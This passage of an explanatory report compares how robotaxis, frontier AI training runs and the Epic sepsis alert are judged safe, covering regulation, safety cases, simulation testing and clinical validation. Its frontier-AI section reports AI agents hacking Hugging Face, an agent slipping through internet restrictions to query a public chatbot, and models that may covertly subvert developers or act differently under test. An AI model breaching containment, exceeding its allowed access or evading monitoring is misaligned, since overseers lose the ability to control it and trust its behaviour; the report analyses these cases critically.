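| EU | One country's vehicle authority | Risk analysis, test results and proof of a safety management system | National law, including product liability | The authority withdraws approval or orders a correction |
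| China | The industry ministry for car models; cities for robotaxi services | Test results and a safety assessment | Local rules vary; in Shenzhen, the owner or operator if there is no driver | The ministry or city suspends the trial; a separate agency handles recalls |

California changed its rules on 29 April 2026. A company must still test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to open a service, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. The rules also address practical problems that crash rates don't measure. A company must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and direct its cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official order. Remote staff must now meet training and qualification standards.

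The DMV can now impose narrower restrictions instead of suspending a whole service. In November, for example, it banned driverless Waymos from freeways but still allowed them on city streets. Since 1 July, police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law (AutoSpies, *New California Law Allow Police To Ticket Robotaxi Companies For Traffic Violations*, 2026). Previously they could cite such a car only for parking violations. The rules also allow driverless heavy trucks in the state, and the Teamsters union is suing over that part (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*).

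California's cities have much less power over driverless cars than the state does. San Francisco took its complaints about Waymo to Washington in July 2026, after traffic jams on Independence Day and malfunctions during a power cut (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

Britain gives local authorities more say. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to pass a "self-driving test", meaning it can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, according to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*. The Act calls for safety principles that hold these vehicles to at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver. It is harder to test with crash statistics, but an assessor can still apply it to a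 particular manoeuvre. By Exponent's account, Cruise's car would have failed it by driving on after hitting someone.

The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold certain safety information, which addresses the kind of omission seen at Cruise. However, many of its provisions were not yet in force in early 2026. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives 2027 as the expected start of wider deployment and reports that insurers were still seeking access to the vehicle data they need to establish who or what was driving.

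A separate permit for passenger services became available in May 2026. It requires the local transport authority's consent, according to Business Motoring's *Government opens applications for self-driving taxi operations* (2026). London's first robotaxi service does not use this permit. Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) reported in September that the service's cars, supplied by the British company Wayve and booked through Uber, run under ordinary private-hire licences that require a human driver. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considers criteria for local consent, including road danger, congestion, disabled access and dealings with emergency services.

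The EU approves a type of vehicle rather than a service. Under Regulation 2022/1426, one country's authority examines the automated driving system, and its approval is valid across the EU, though each country still controls where driverless vehicles may operate. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management and tests its claims, and the manufacturer must keep reporting incidents after approval. As adopted in 2022, the regulation covered only small series, up to 1,500 cars of one type a year.

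The regulation suggests a target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles. The American rate is nearly three deaths over the same distance. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about 750 million miles without a death to demonstrate that it meets the target. Nobody can do that before approval, so the authority has to rely largely on analysis, simulation and audits. A new EU liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and should make it easier for victims to claim against a manufacturer.

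China's recent rules are partly a response to a crash involving a car with a driver. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 that had been running on driver assistance hit a barrier at motorway roadworks in Anhui province, killing three students. The following month, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising such systems as "autonomous" or "smart" driving, not to test unfinished features on customers, and to get approval for remote updates to driver assistance. These measures concern Level 2 systems, where the danger is that a driver trusts the car too much.

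China approves particular models with higher levels of automation for limited trials. In December 2025, the ministry cleared the first two Level 3 cars, limiting them to set roads in Beijing and Chongqing. Cities license the driverless taxi services. With a one-off permit, a company can change the software the next day. Requiring approval for updates addresses this weakness, but it could delay an urgent repair, such as Waymo's correction for school buses, unless the regulator has a fast procedure for fixes.

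### Bills in Congress

The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, would limit what states can demand of companies that run driverless cars and would require federal safety standards by September 2027. Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* reports that a committee approved the bill 12 to 11 in February 2026. Only 23 members voted, so it was probably a subcommittee. Congress did not enact earlier versions from 2017 and 2021.

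The bill would stop states from banning automated driving systems "in whole or in part", according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026). This could put California's power to suspend a company like Cruise in doubt. Companies would have 30 days to report a serious crash to a federal database, whereas Cruise's first report to NHTSA was due within one day. States could not demand the same data directly. But a draft of the bill would also have made companies report their commercial mileage every quarter, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*. That would let outsiders calculate crash rates for companies that now keep their mileage private.

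A second bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, covers commercial trucks and buses that cross state lines. A House committee approved it by 62 to 2 on 22 May 2026. The headline of Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) wrongly implies that the whole House passed it. The bill would give the transport department two years to write a standard under which manufacturers use a safety case to show that their vehicles are at least as safe as human-driven ones. Manufacturers would certify this themselves, and the courts would still decide liability for crashes, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*.

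Federal regulators can change some rules without a new law. In June, the transport department proposed no longer requiring brake pedals in highly automated cars (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). In July, the government was working on requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

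### Does waiting for approval cost lives?

Supporters of faster deployment argue that while regulators deliberate, people keep dying in crashes that better drivers would avoid. Tesla says the SELF DRIVE Act will save American lives. *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), an opinion piece from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticizes the state's permit process as slow and bureaucratic.

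Waymo's record gives this argument some support. By the company's own figures, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. Suppose a permit takes six months, during which a new fleet would otherwise have replaced 50 million miles of human driving. If the fleet is as safe as Waymo's, the delay causes about 155 injury crashes. If its injury crash rate is twice that of human drivers, the delay prevents about 190. With only these two possibilities, the delay reduces expected injury crashes only if the chance that the fleet is dangerous is above 45%.

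The case for waiting weakens further if the regulator can stop a dangerous fleet quickly. If stopping it took one month instead of six, the fleet would cause about 31 extra crashes, and waiting would be justified only if the chance that the fleet is dangerous exceeded 83%. But the regulator can act quickly only if it learns of the danger. Cruise's cars stayed on California's roads for three weeks after the crash, and for much of that time the DMV did not know that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

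Requiring approval also need not keep the cars off the road. Under staged permits, a company can collect evidence with a safety driver on board, who could have stopped Cruise's car from dragging the woman. Delay is a much stronger objection to requiring hundreds of millions of miles of driving before a service opens than to requiring a track test in which the car hits a dummy and must then stay still.

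## Safety cases and independent driving tests

A new robotaxi service cannot wait until it has driven the 275 million miles without a death in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, so much of the evidence for its safety must come from other sources. Engineers have two main ways to provide it. The developer can write a safety case, which explains why the system should be safe and what supports each step of the reasoning. An outside body can also test the car in staged and simulated traffic, where dangerous situations occur far more often than on real roads.

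### A small safety case for school buses

A safety case has to show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment", according to UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products quoted in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). The developer makes a claim, presents test results, driving records and analyses as evidence, and argues why that evidence supports the claim. A thousand clean runs in a simulator, for example, support a claim about real streets only if there is reason to think that the simulator resembles those streets.

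Take the claim that a driverless car illegally passes a stopped school bus in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. To obey the law, the car must recognise the bus, stop for it and stay stopped until its signals end. A failure at any of these steps can cause a violation, so the failure rates of all three must add up to less than 1 in 10,000, or 10 in 100,000. A developer might divide that allowance as follows (the figures are hypothetical):

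| Claim | Failures allowed per 100,000 encounters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the bus and its signals in time | 4 | Recorded encounters, checked against footage from the buses' own cameras |
| After recognising the bus, the car stops | 3 | Recorded encounters replayed in simulation, and staged tests with borrowed buses |
| Nothing makes the car move off too early | 3 | A review of every rule and person able to overrule the stop, and tests of remote staff |

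Dividing the claim makes each part harder to prove. By the rule of three, 30,000 encounters without a failure would support the whole claim, but a part with a limit of 3 in 100,000 needs 100,000 trials without a failure. Dividing the claim helps only if the parts are much easier to test than the whole.

Suppose, for example, that the cars ask remote staff about a bus in one encounter in 100, and that a wrong answer always leads to a violation. Staff could then give at most 3 wrong answers in 1,000, even if nothing else overruled a stop. A run of 1,000 correct answers would support that limit. Collecting 1,000 such questions on the road would take 100,000 encounters, but the company could mix 1,000 recorded clips into the staff's ordinary work within weeks.

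The weakest claim is that nothing makes the car move off too early. Waymo's cars have done so because of a rule in the August 2025 software about not blocking buses and, in January 2026, because a remote agent gave a wrong answer. The evidence has to cover everything that could overrule a stop, and nobody can be sure that the list is complete. A developer who checked every software rule after the August fault would still have missed the possibility of an agent's error. Writing the claim down at least lets a reviewer look for missing causes before a child is at risk.

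### What the standards cover

ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's components, such as a camera that fails or a computer that crashes. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the design is not good enough for the situation. Waymo's rule about blocking buses is an example, because the software did what its engineers had built it to do. The Cruise crash of 2023 is another, because Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to it. UL 4600 covers the whole safety case, including whether its argument is coherent.

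These standards also define how much risk is too much. Under ISO 26262, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in the circumstances by society's moral standards. Under ISO 21448, a developer applies this definition by setting an acceptance criterion and a validation target, the value used to argue that the system meets the criterion. For the school-bus claim, the criterion could be at most one violation in 10,000 encounters, and the target could be 30,000 encounters without a violation.

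None of these definitions gives a number for the acceptable level of risk. UL 4600 defines "acceptable" as sufficient to achieve the overall risk determined in the safety case, so a developer who writes the case also sets that level unless a regulator does.

Liu and colleagues object that all three standards cover the vehicle and its functions rather than how its driving affects surrounding traffic. A car with every part working might brake so hard for a minor hazard that the driver behind hits it, or stay in another driver's blind spot and make a dangerous lane change more likely. The objection applies most clearly to ISO 26262. UL 4600 is broad enough to include such behaviour, but developers must identify it themselves and choose how to measure it.

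### How Waymo argues its case

The main claim in Waymo's safety case is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Favarò and colleagues, who work for the company, divide the hazards into those in the car's architecture, those in its driving behaviour and those that arise while the service operates. Waymo sets acceptance criteria for each class and writes its claims in tables, in ordinary language. The case covers the whole ride-hailing service, including roadside and remote assistance, so the agent's mistake in January 2026 falls within its scope.

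Waymo (2023) says it reassesses its safety case when conditions change, such as when it enters a new city or introduces a new vehicle. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how, after launch, the company monitors whether its cars meet the measures it based its approval on. This monitoring works only if those measures include events such as illegally passing a school bus, as well as crashes.

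The company also checks whether its case is credible by examining the argument from the top down, the evidence from the bottom up, and whether staff have put the method into practice. Favarò and colleagues call their publication "a methods paper, not a results paper". It explains how Waymo builds its case but does not include the case, so readers cannot look for the weakest part of the argument as they can in the school-bus example.

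In 2021, Waymo proposed that federal regulation should begin with manufacturers certifying their own safety cases. One criticism is that developers would both set the test and judge whether they had passed it. Favarò and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson on a related problem, confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is, and they may build the argument after making the decision. Waymo hopes that publishing its method will reduce this concern. Outsiders can then criticise the method, but they cannot tell from it whether Waymo left unfavourable results out of its safety case.

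In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme (Waymo, 2025). The auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme followed ISO 15026-2, an international standard for safety cases, and guidance from an industry consortium. They also observed Waymo's remote assistance for several days and found that it followed the consortium's recommended practice.

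About two months later, the remote agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer about the school bus. Even a well-run operation makes some mistakes, so this one does not show that the audit was wrong. But the audit, as Waymo describes it, assessed procedures and training and did not report how often agents answer incorrectly. Waymo had also stressed that its cars do not rely solely on an agent's answer, yet this car drove on after the wrong answer. To test the claim in the safety case, an auditor would need to know how often agents answer incorrectly and how often the software rejects those answers.

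### Testing driving skills

An outside tester can avoid some of these problems by ignoring the developer's reasoning and watching how the car drives. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a two-part method for this. The first part tests the car on set driving skills, much like a driving licence test. The second puts the car in simulated traffic to estimate how often it crashes.

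For the skills test, the researchers chose 14 tasks, such as following another car, turning left across oncoming traffic and stopping for a pedestrian. They described most of these tasks with a few numbers each. When another car cuts in, for example, the difficulty depends on how far ahead it is and how much slower it is going. They extracted 11,701 cases of cutting in from recorded traffic and used them to work out which combinations of distance and speed difference occur and how hard human drivers brake in them.

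They then selected more cases from the dangerous end of the range. They left out cases in which the car hardly has to react and cases in which a crash is unavoidable. The hardest remaining cases require stronger braking than about 99% of drivers used in the recordings. The car attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

The 95% confidence that Liu and colleagues attach to a pass is weaker than it sounds. They assume that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones, with "similar" defined more narrowly for harder cases, but a learned model may pass one case and fail a similar one. Three attempts are also too few to reliably catch occasional failures, since a car that crashes in 10% of attempts at a case has a 73% chance of passing it.

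### Making dangerous events more frequent

Dangerous events are rare on ordinary roads, so the traffic test makes them more frequent. Its simulator copies normal human driving and adds human error by making drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle. It then uses a statistical method called importance sampling. At each moment it identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash with the car under test and makes a dangerous manoeuvre by that vehicle much more likely, while the other vehicles behave normally.

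Suppose drivers in real traffic cut in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and the car under test crashes in one in 100 of those cases. It would then have one such crash per million miles, so a tester would need about 100 million miles to see 100 of them. If the simulator produces a dangerous cut-in every 10 miles, 1,000 times as often, the tester would need only about 100,000 simulated miles.

The raw result would make the car look 1,000 times too dangerous, so the tester counts each crash as one-thousandth of a crash. The 100 crashes then count as 0.1 crashes in 100,000 miles, or one per million, which is the correct rate. In general, the estimated probability of a crash per run is

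P ≈ (1/n) × Σ wᵢcᵢ

where n is the number of runs and cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The weight wᵢ is the probability of that run's traffic in ordinary conditions divided by its probability in the simulator. If a run contains several manoeuvres that the simulator made more likely, the tester multiplies their weights together.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of ordinary traffic. If drivers in a city cut in dangerously twice as often as the simulator assumes, the true crash rate from this cause is twice the estimate. The Michigan simulator produced 2.93 crashes per million miles for human drivers, close to the actual 3.00 in the local data. This agreement is reassuring, but it is partly a result of the researchers adjusting the simulated errors to match crash statistics.

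Importance sampling saves the most time when the tester knows in advance which situations are likely to cause failures. The Michigan simulator measures how dangerous a manoeuvre is by how a human driver would cope with it. An automated car may fail where a person would have no trouble, as Waymo's cars did beside stopped school buses. The simulation can still produce such failures, but the weighting does not make them appear sooner.

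### What happened when Autoware took the test

Liu and colleagues tried the method on Autoware.Universe, free driving software that many researchers use. In simulation, Liu and colleagues found that it showed 6 of the 14 skills. It failed the other eight by very different margins:

| Task | Runs | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 99 | 79% |
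| Avoid an oncoming vehicle that enters the car's lane | 153 | 71% |
| Respond to a vehicle turning left | 297 | 56% |
| Respond to a vehicle entering a roundabout | 222 | 46% |
| Turn right | 111 | 32% |
| Enter a roundabout | 120 | 7% |
| Respond to a vehicle turning right | 216 | 3% |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 273 | 3% |

The pass mark makes the last three failures hard to interpret. Many of the cases are deliberately difficult, and human drivers did not take the same test, so a careful person might also have had a few collisions. The worst results are much clearer. Autoware avoided the pedestrian in all 150 runs at a crosswalk but hit the pedestrian in most runs away from a crosswalk.

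Autoware also showed problems in some of the tests it passed. In 81% of runs where another vehicle cut in, it reacted more cautiously than human drivers normally do. Excessive caution can lead to collisions from behind, and a test that counts only crashes with the vehicle in front would miss them.

In the traffic test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated version of Mcity, the university's test track, and had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles. That is about 1,000 times the human rate of 3 per million miles. The researchers also found faults they had not thought to test for. In one small roundabout, when a vehicle entered at a particular position, the software planned a new path and then got stuck. The developers fixed this fault after the researchers reported it.

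A software package that crashes every 330 miles is easy to test with this method, because even unweighted simulation would produce plenty of crashes. The weighting would matter far more for a car with a crash rate close to a human driver's, which would need about 33 million unweighted miles to have 100 crashes. Liu and colleagues have not yet demonstrated the traffic test on such a car.

These results do not describe commercial robotaxis. Liu and colleagues say that Autoware may not perform as well as systems such as Waymo's, and the road record suggests that it performs far worse. Autoware's simulated crash rate was about 400 times the 7.4 per million miles that driverless Waymos reported up to 2024. The test was easier than real driving in one respect, because the researchers told Autoware where every object was, so it could not make mistakes in recognising vehicles or people. It drove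 only in daytime, in fair weather and at up to 30 mph.

The team tested one commercial product, a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, on the real track. A robotic platform moved a dummy car or a dummy child into its path, and the Tesla avoided a collision in all ten cases. These results show that the test is practical, but at 95% confidence they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

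Testers can run the track test without the developer's help, because the team attached only a position recorder to the Tesla. The traffic test is harder to run independently because testers need access to the system, either to run the driving software in a simulator or to feed simulated vehicles into a real car's software. To get a crash rate for a commercial robotaxi before launch, a regulator would probably have to require developers to provide that access.

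It would also have to extend the skills test. Liu and colleagues checked only one traffic law, stopping at a red light, and none of their 14 tasks involves a school bus. A car could have driven past a school bus's stop arm without failing any task, as long as it didn't hit a child. A safety case can help because an outside tester could turn each of its claims, such as that the car stays stopped for a school bus, into a task.

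### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

Developers of general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots and software agents, have started to borrow this approach. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that companies building the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published sketches of such arguments. It considered a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible" and instead proposed a clear argument that others could check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe. It thought a complete case could run to hundreds of pages. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate over such cases as "nascent".

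Anthropic took its definition of a safety case from the UK's AI Safety Institute, and the wording is the same as in UL 4600. The phrase "a given application in a given environment" is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. A robotaxi has one application, and its developer can describe the environment by city, road, speed and weather. A general-purpose model writes programs, answers questions and operates other software for millions of people, and nobody can list in advance everything they will ask it to do.

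OpenAI proposed a limited form of safety case after its AI agents hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

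The documents would cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the computing environment contains it and how people monitor it. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another member of staff would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, and the training team would have to reply. Any senior reviewer could veto the run, and training would pause automatically if nobody answered a high-priority alert in time. The dissent is a useful check on confirmation bias, though its author would still work for OpenAI.

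According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, these guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. This limited scope makes the safety case easier to write. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training should have no live internet access and describes how the company has isolated its research systems. OpenAI can therefore list much of what a model in training can reach, as Waymo can list the streets its cars may use.

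The case then depends heavily on the claim that the model cannot get out. Like the claim that nothing will make a car move off too early, this has to rule out an open-ended list of causes. OpenAI has its strongest models try to escape, which is a good way to find gaps but cannot show that none remain. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions in September and put questions to a public chatbot. Thezvi also worries that OpenAI's guidelines list precautions, and doubts that all of them together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. In terms of the school-bus example, the guidelines describe plenty of evidence to collect but include less of the argument that would connect it to an acceptable level of risk.

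After release, the developer can no longer rely on a closed environment and must base its safety case mainly on how the model behaves. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward such subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it.

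The weakest point in the safety case is the claim that monitoring would reveal subversion, because the evidence for two of the other claims depends on it. If monitors can't recognise subversion, a clean record in tests and internal use is weak evidence of safety. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track this. Clean tests of such a model would not show how often it fails in use.

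Apollo's work is closer to a test of the safety case than TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's procedures was. Apollo will publish two reports, from which OpenAI may remove confidential information but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The assessors also have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

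On 30 November, OpenAI suggested another way to decide when a safety case is needed. Developers would agree on capability thresholds and show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each one, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). One proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. A threshold would tell reviewers exactly when to require a safety case. But two models with the same perplexity could have different tools and users, so developers would still have to argue separately that each one is safe in use.

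## The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Prompt fluids and antibiotics improve the odds of survival. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that linked each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. But the early signs, such as a fever or a fast pulse, also occur in many patients who don't have sepsis, and doctors often recognise it late.

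Epic Systems released a model in 2018 to give doctors earlier warning of sepsis. In 2021, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used the company's record software. Epic built the model from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each item it takes from a patient's record, such as a laboratory result, by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software alerts a doctor or nurse.

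By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the model, according to the Fierce Healthcare article *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Researchers published what they described as its first independent test only after it was in use this widely.

### What 1,000 hospital stays looked like

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, according to 2 Minute Medicine, or about 66 in every 1,000. With an alert threshold of 6, the model would have produced these results per 1,000 stays:

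| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The alert's sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis whom it flagged, was 33% (22 of 66). Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it did not flag, was 83% (775 of 934). Patient Safety Solutions gives both percentages. The alert's positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, was 12% (22 of 181), so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

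The absence of an alert was also weak evidence that a patient did not have sepsis. Of the 819 patients without an alert, 44 (5.4%) had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients.

Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is. If only 20 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would catch about 7 of them and raise 167 false alarms, and its positive predictive value would fall to 4%. A hospital therefore can't assume that alerts will be as reliable on its own wards as they were elsewhere.

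All these figures also change with the threshold. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but causes more false alarms. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

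A high AUC doesn't guarantee a useful alert, because AUC doesn't measure how many false alarms staff will face. The review *Transforming sepsis management* therefore recommends also reporting sensitivity and positive predictive value at the threshold a hospital would use.

### Why the model did worse than Epic had reported

The Michigan study was an external validation, meaning it tested the model on patients from places other than those where Epic had built it. Models often do worse in such tests because of distribution shift, but here the researchers had also changed the definition of success.

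Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic had in effect trained the model to predict which cases doctors would recognise as sepsis, and when. His team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and disregarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

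Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition of sepsis. A later study by Cull and colleagues (2023) supports this. It identified sepsis from billing codes and found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range, according to Dutta and colleagues. But a hospital wants to find the patients its doctors would otherwise miss, and Epic's definition left out many of them.

The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders them usually suspects an infection already, so if the score rises afterwards, it may be accurate but the doctor learns nothing new from it. Kamran and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by counting only the predictions made before treatment began. The model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

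When researchers later tested the same model at four health systems under a single definition of sepsis, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Neither explanation above accounts for these differences. The model's weights are fixed, so it can't adapt to hospitals whose patients are sicker or whose staff order tests at different times.

### The second version

Epic released a redesigned model in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It uses the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which requires signs of organ damage around the time that doctors suspect an infection. Each health system can also train the model on its own records. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, trained it on about 250,000 patient encounters.

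These changes address the faults in the first version, and the new one is clearly better. A 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi, in the emergency department of one hospital, found an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the original. The largest test so far is by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, and the new version did better than the old one at all of them. To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score:

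| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The last column matters because the model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. The researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. If those patients counted as missed, sensitivity would fall from 60% to somewhere between 42% (Michigan) and 54% (Emory). Counting them this way may overstate the problem, since many were probably visibly ill on arrival and staff may not have needed an alert.

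Among the patients the model identified, its score typically crossed the alert threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a doctor first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test. That early warning would be useful if staff acted on it. But the model recalculates its score throughout a patient's stay, so one patient can trigger many alerts. Staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

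The study may also overstate the model's accuracy because its alerts were already in use. An alert can prompt a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of how Sepsis-3 identifies a case, so the alert could help create the diagnosis it is then counted as correctly predicting. The researchers found no significant change in how often patients met the definition after the new model came into use, which suggests the effect was small.

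Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem with a silent test at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals. For more than five months in 2024, the software calculated scores but did not show them to clinicians. Over 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89, so the improvement does not depend on alerts influencing doctors. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, half of them at least 3.4 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis. It flagged 21% of all encounters, and only 11% of those involved sepsis.

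The AUC of 0.89 overstates how useful the model would be on a ward. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, most of whom were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. The result also depended on the definition of sepsis. Under one based on Medicare's quality rules, the AUC rose to 0.94, but the positive predictive value at the best-balanced threshold was only 7%, because 1.2% of encounters met that definition.

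Epic told researchers that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original. The original had a known weakness, and the better version had been available for years.

### Do patients live longer?

An accurate alert helps patients only if it leads to earlier treatment. Dutta and colleagues found just one study that suggested better outcomes with Epic's model. In that study, by Cull and colleagues, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after one hospital introduced an alert based on the model's first version than before.

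The hospital may have started to count milder cases as sepsis. Suppose that 100 patients have a sepsis code in their records and 20 of them die. After an awareness campaign, staff also code 50 milder cases that they would previously have recorded as ordinary infections, and 2 of those patients die. The odds of death fall by 31%, from 20 deaths per 80 survivors to 22 deaths per 128 survivors, although the same people die as before.

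The evidence is better for another tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) followed its use at five hospitals. Among patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die than those whose alert was not confirmed in that time. Unlike a study of accuracy, this one links the alert to what staff did and what happened to the patient.

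But nobody randomly assigned patients to a quick or slow response. Clinicians may have responded fastest on well-staffed wards, where patients would have done better anyway, or in cases where the diagnosis was clear. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but could adjust only for what the records contained. Both groups had alerts, so the comparison measures the benefit of a prompt response, not of installing the software. A hospital could measure the software's benefit by running the model on every patient and showing clinicians the alerts for a randomly chosen half.

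### How the software spread without review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
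2. It works with medical information about a patient, or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to that professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The exemption assumes that a doctor will catch the software's mistakes. This is reasonable for a reminder about a drug interaction, because the doctor can look up the drugs. A sepsis score is much harder to check. A doctor can examine the patient, but can't tell from one examination that the developer trained the model on billing codes or that it misses two-thirds of cases.

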